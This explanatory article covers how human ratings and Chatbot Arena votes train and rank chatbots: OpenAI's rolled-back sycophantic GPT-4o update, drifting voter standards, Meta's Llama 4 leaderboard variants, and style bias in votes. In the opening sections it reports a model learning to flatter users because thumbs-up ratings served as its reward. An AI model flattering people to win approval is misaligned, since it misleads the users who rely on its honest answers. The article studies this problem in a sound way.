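OpenAI chose to trust the users over the experts, and later called this "the wrong call." In its A/B tests, it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses and patterns of use. Since the ratings had also become a training reward, the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get thumbs-up ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same people whose choices trained it. OpenAI's evaluation had the same weakness as its training signal,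 even if the individual users were different.

The update reached all users on April 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models early, and offer users a choice of personalities.

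The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the change, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are a plausible cause, since people often rate flattering answers highly. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the reward based on that data.

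According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training to reduce it. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

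### Changing standards

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also hard to compare over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes cast on the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. Visitors could vote for either response, declare a tie or say that both were bad.

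For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Better models probably raised people's expectations, though voters may also have become better at spotting flaws.

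The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so comparisons stayed stable while absolute verdicts drifted. A thumbs-down is also an absolute verdict, so a developer that pools several years of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be mixing different standards. For the same reason, a rise in complaints doesn't prove that a model has become worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's general shift.

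### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by these votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes before seeing their names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score, $s$, for each language model:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \sigma(s_m - s_{m'})$$

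A reward model scores individual responses, whereas this score averages over everything visitors ask. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so the calculation divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own.

On the public scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings. That 24-point gap implies Gemini would win only 53% of decisive votes between them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 1503.

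Small gaps still matter commercially. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena has collected more than 10 million votes, and that by June 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies.

### Llama 4 and selective submission

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). The version Meta released for download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

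LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed that the model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

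The two versions allow a rare comparison between a model tuned for votes and the released one. But Meta didn't publish how their training differed, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap came from style.

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before the release. LMArena published scores only for models that their developers released, so a developer could test many variants and release the highest-scoring one.

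Publishing only the highest-scoring of several models can raise the published score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 50 identical models and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each rating would be about 6 points, and the highest of the 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a similar inflation of about 11 points, which shrinks as new votes come in. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical models, they scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margins of error.

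Variants that differ in quality or style allow larger gains. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, although their margins of error overlapped slightly. Singh and colleagues simulated testing 10 to 20 variants and found gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily.

LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers find the model people prefer. Willison replies that letting developers hide their other scores encourages them to game the rankings. LMArena is right that luck explains little of a large lead. But a model variant can win votes through features that don't make it more useful, and new votes from the same kind of visitor won't correct this bias.

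LMArena has since tightened its rules. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the site marks the score as provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, it also required written confirmation that the tested model was identical to the one planned for release (Arena, 2026). These rules address the mismatch between tested and released models in the Llama 4 case, but developers can still release a model whose style was chosen to win votes.

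### What winning votes does to style

To separate style from other qualities, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features, $z$, to the formula for the ratings:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \sigma(s_m - s_{m'} + \gamma^\top z)$$

The fitted weights $\gamma$ show how strongly each feature is related to winning. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two responses' token counts divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest weight. After this correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

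*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and emojis to the style factors that Chatbot Arena's ranking can correct for. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat them, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Emojis themselves had almost no relationship with winning. In the corrected ranking, the experimental Llama 4 model dropped and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

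The corrected rankings rest on correlations, so they can't prove that style itself wins votes. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on the site's data more directly, by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. With none of the site's data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of a set of difficult prompts from the site. This rose to 42.7% when the site's data made up 30% of the mixture, and to 49.9% at 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Since only the data differed, this is evidence that training on the site's data caused the higher win rates. But LMArena points out that a language model judged the responses, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on votes would do.

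### How laboratories use comparisons now

Developers' reports describe human comparisons as one of several training signals. Others include the verifiable rewards used for Nemotron 3 Super, the AI feedback used for Olmo 3 and the written principles used for Claude. Human comparisons remain useful where neither a program nor a written rule captures what people want.

Some developers now train several specialist models and then combine them into one. The final model writes responses, and developers train it on these using the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. If one specialist learned from human comparisons, those comparisons affect the final model only through that specialist.

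Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become much larger. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67% of their computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. He also compares the two stages for individual models, in hours of processor time:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
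|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is Lambert's estimate, because its developer didn't publish the number of processors. Processor time also overstates reinforcement learning's share of the calculations, because much of the time spent on reinforcement learning goes to generating responses, which uses the processors less efficiently.

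Most of this growth isn't training on human preferences. Lambert describes large runs in which models act as agents in about a million environments, which are tasks with tools and a way to score the result. Beam's training generated more than 100 million attempts. If people had compared them in pairs at one minute per pair, about 400 full-time raters would have needed a year. A learned reward model could score that many attempts, but for most such tasks developers use programs or written criteria.

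Training that uses a small share of computing can still have a large effect on a model's behavior, as InstructGPT's fine-tuning did. The estimates therefore measure where developers use their computing, but not how much human preferences shape the way a chatbot talks to people.

### What outsiders cannot know

The largest developers don't publish enough to settle that question. Outsiders generally don't know how many comparisons a company collects, what instructions its raters follow or how much weight each reward gets. They also can't tell whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still a training reward. OpenAI described its use of these ratings in detail only after the April update failed.

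Researchers can measure whether a new release flatters users more or refuses fewer requests, but to trace the change to human comparisons, they would need versions of the model trained with and without those comparisons. Even a sudden change in behavior may not come from training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, a day before it began replacing the model.
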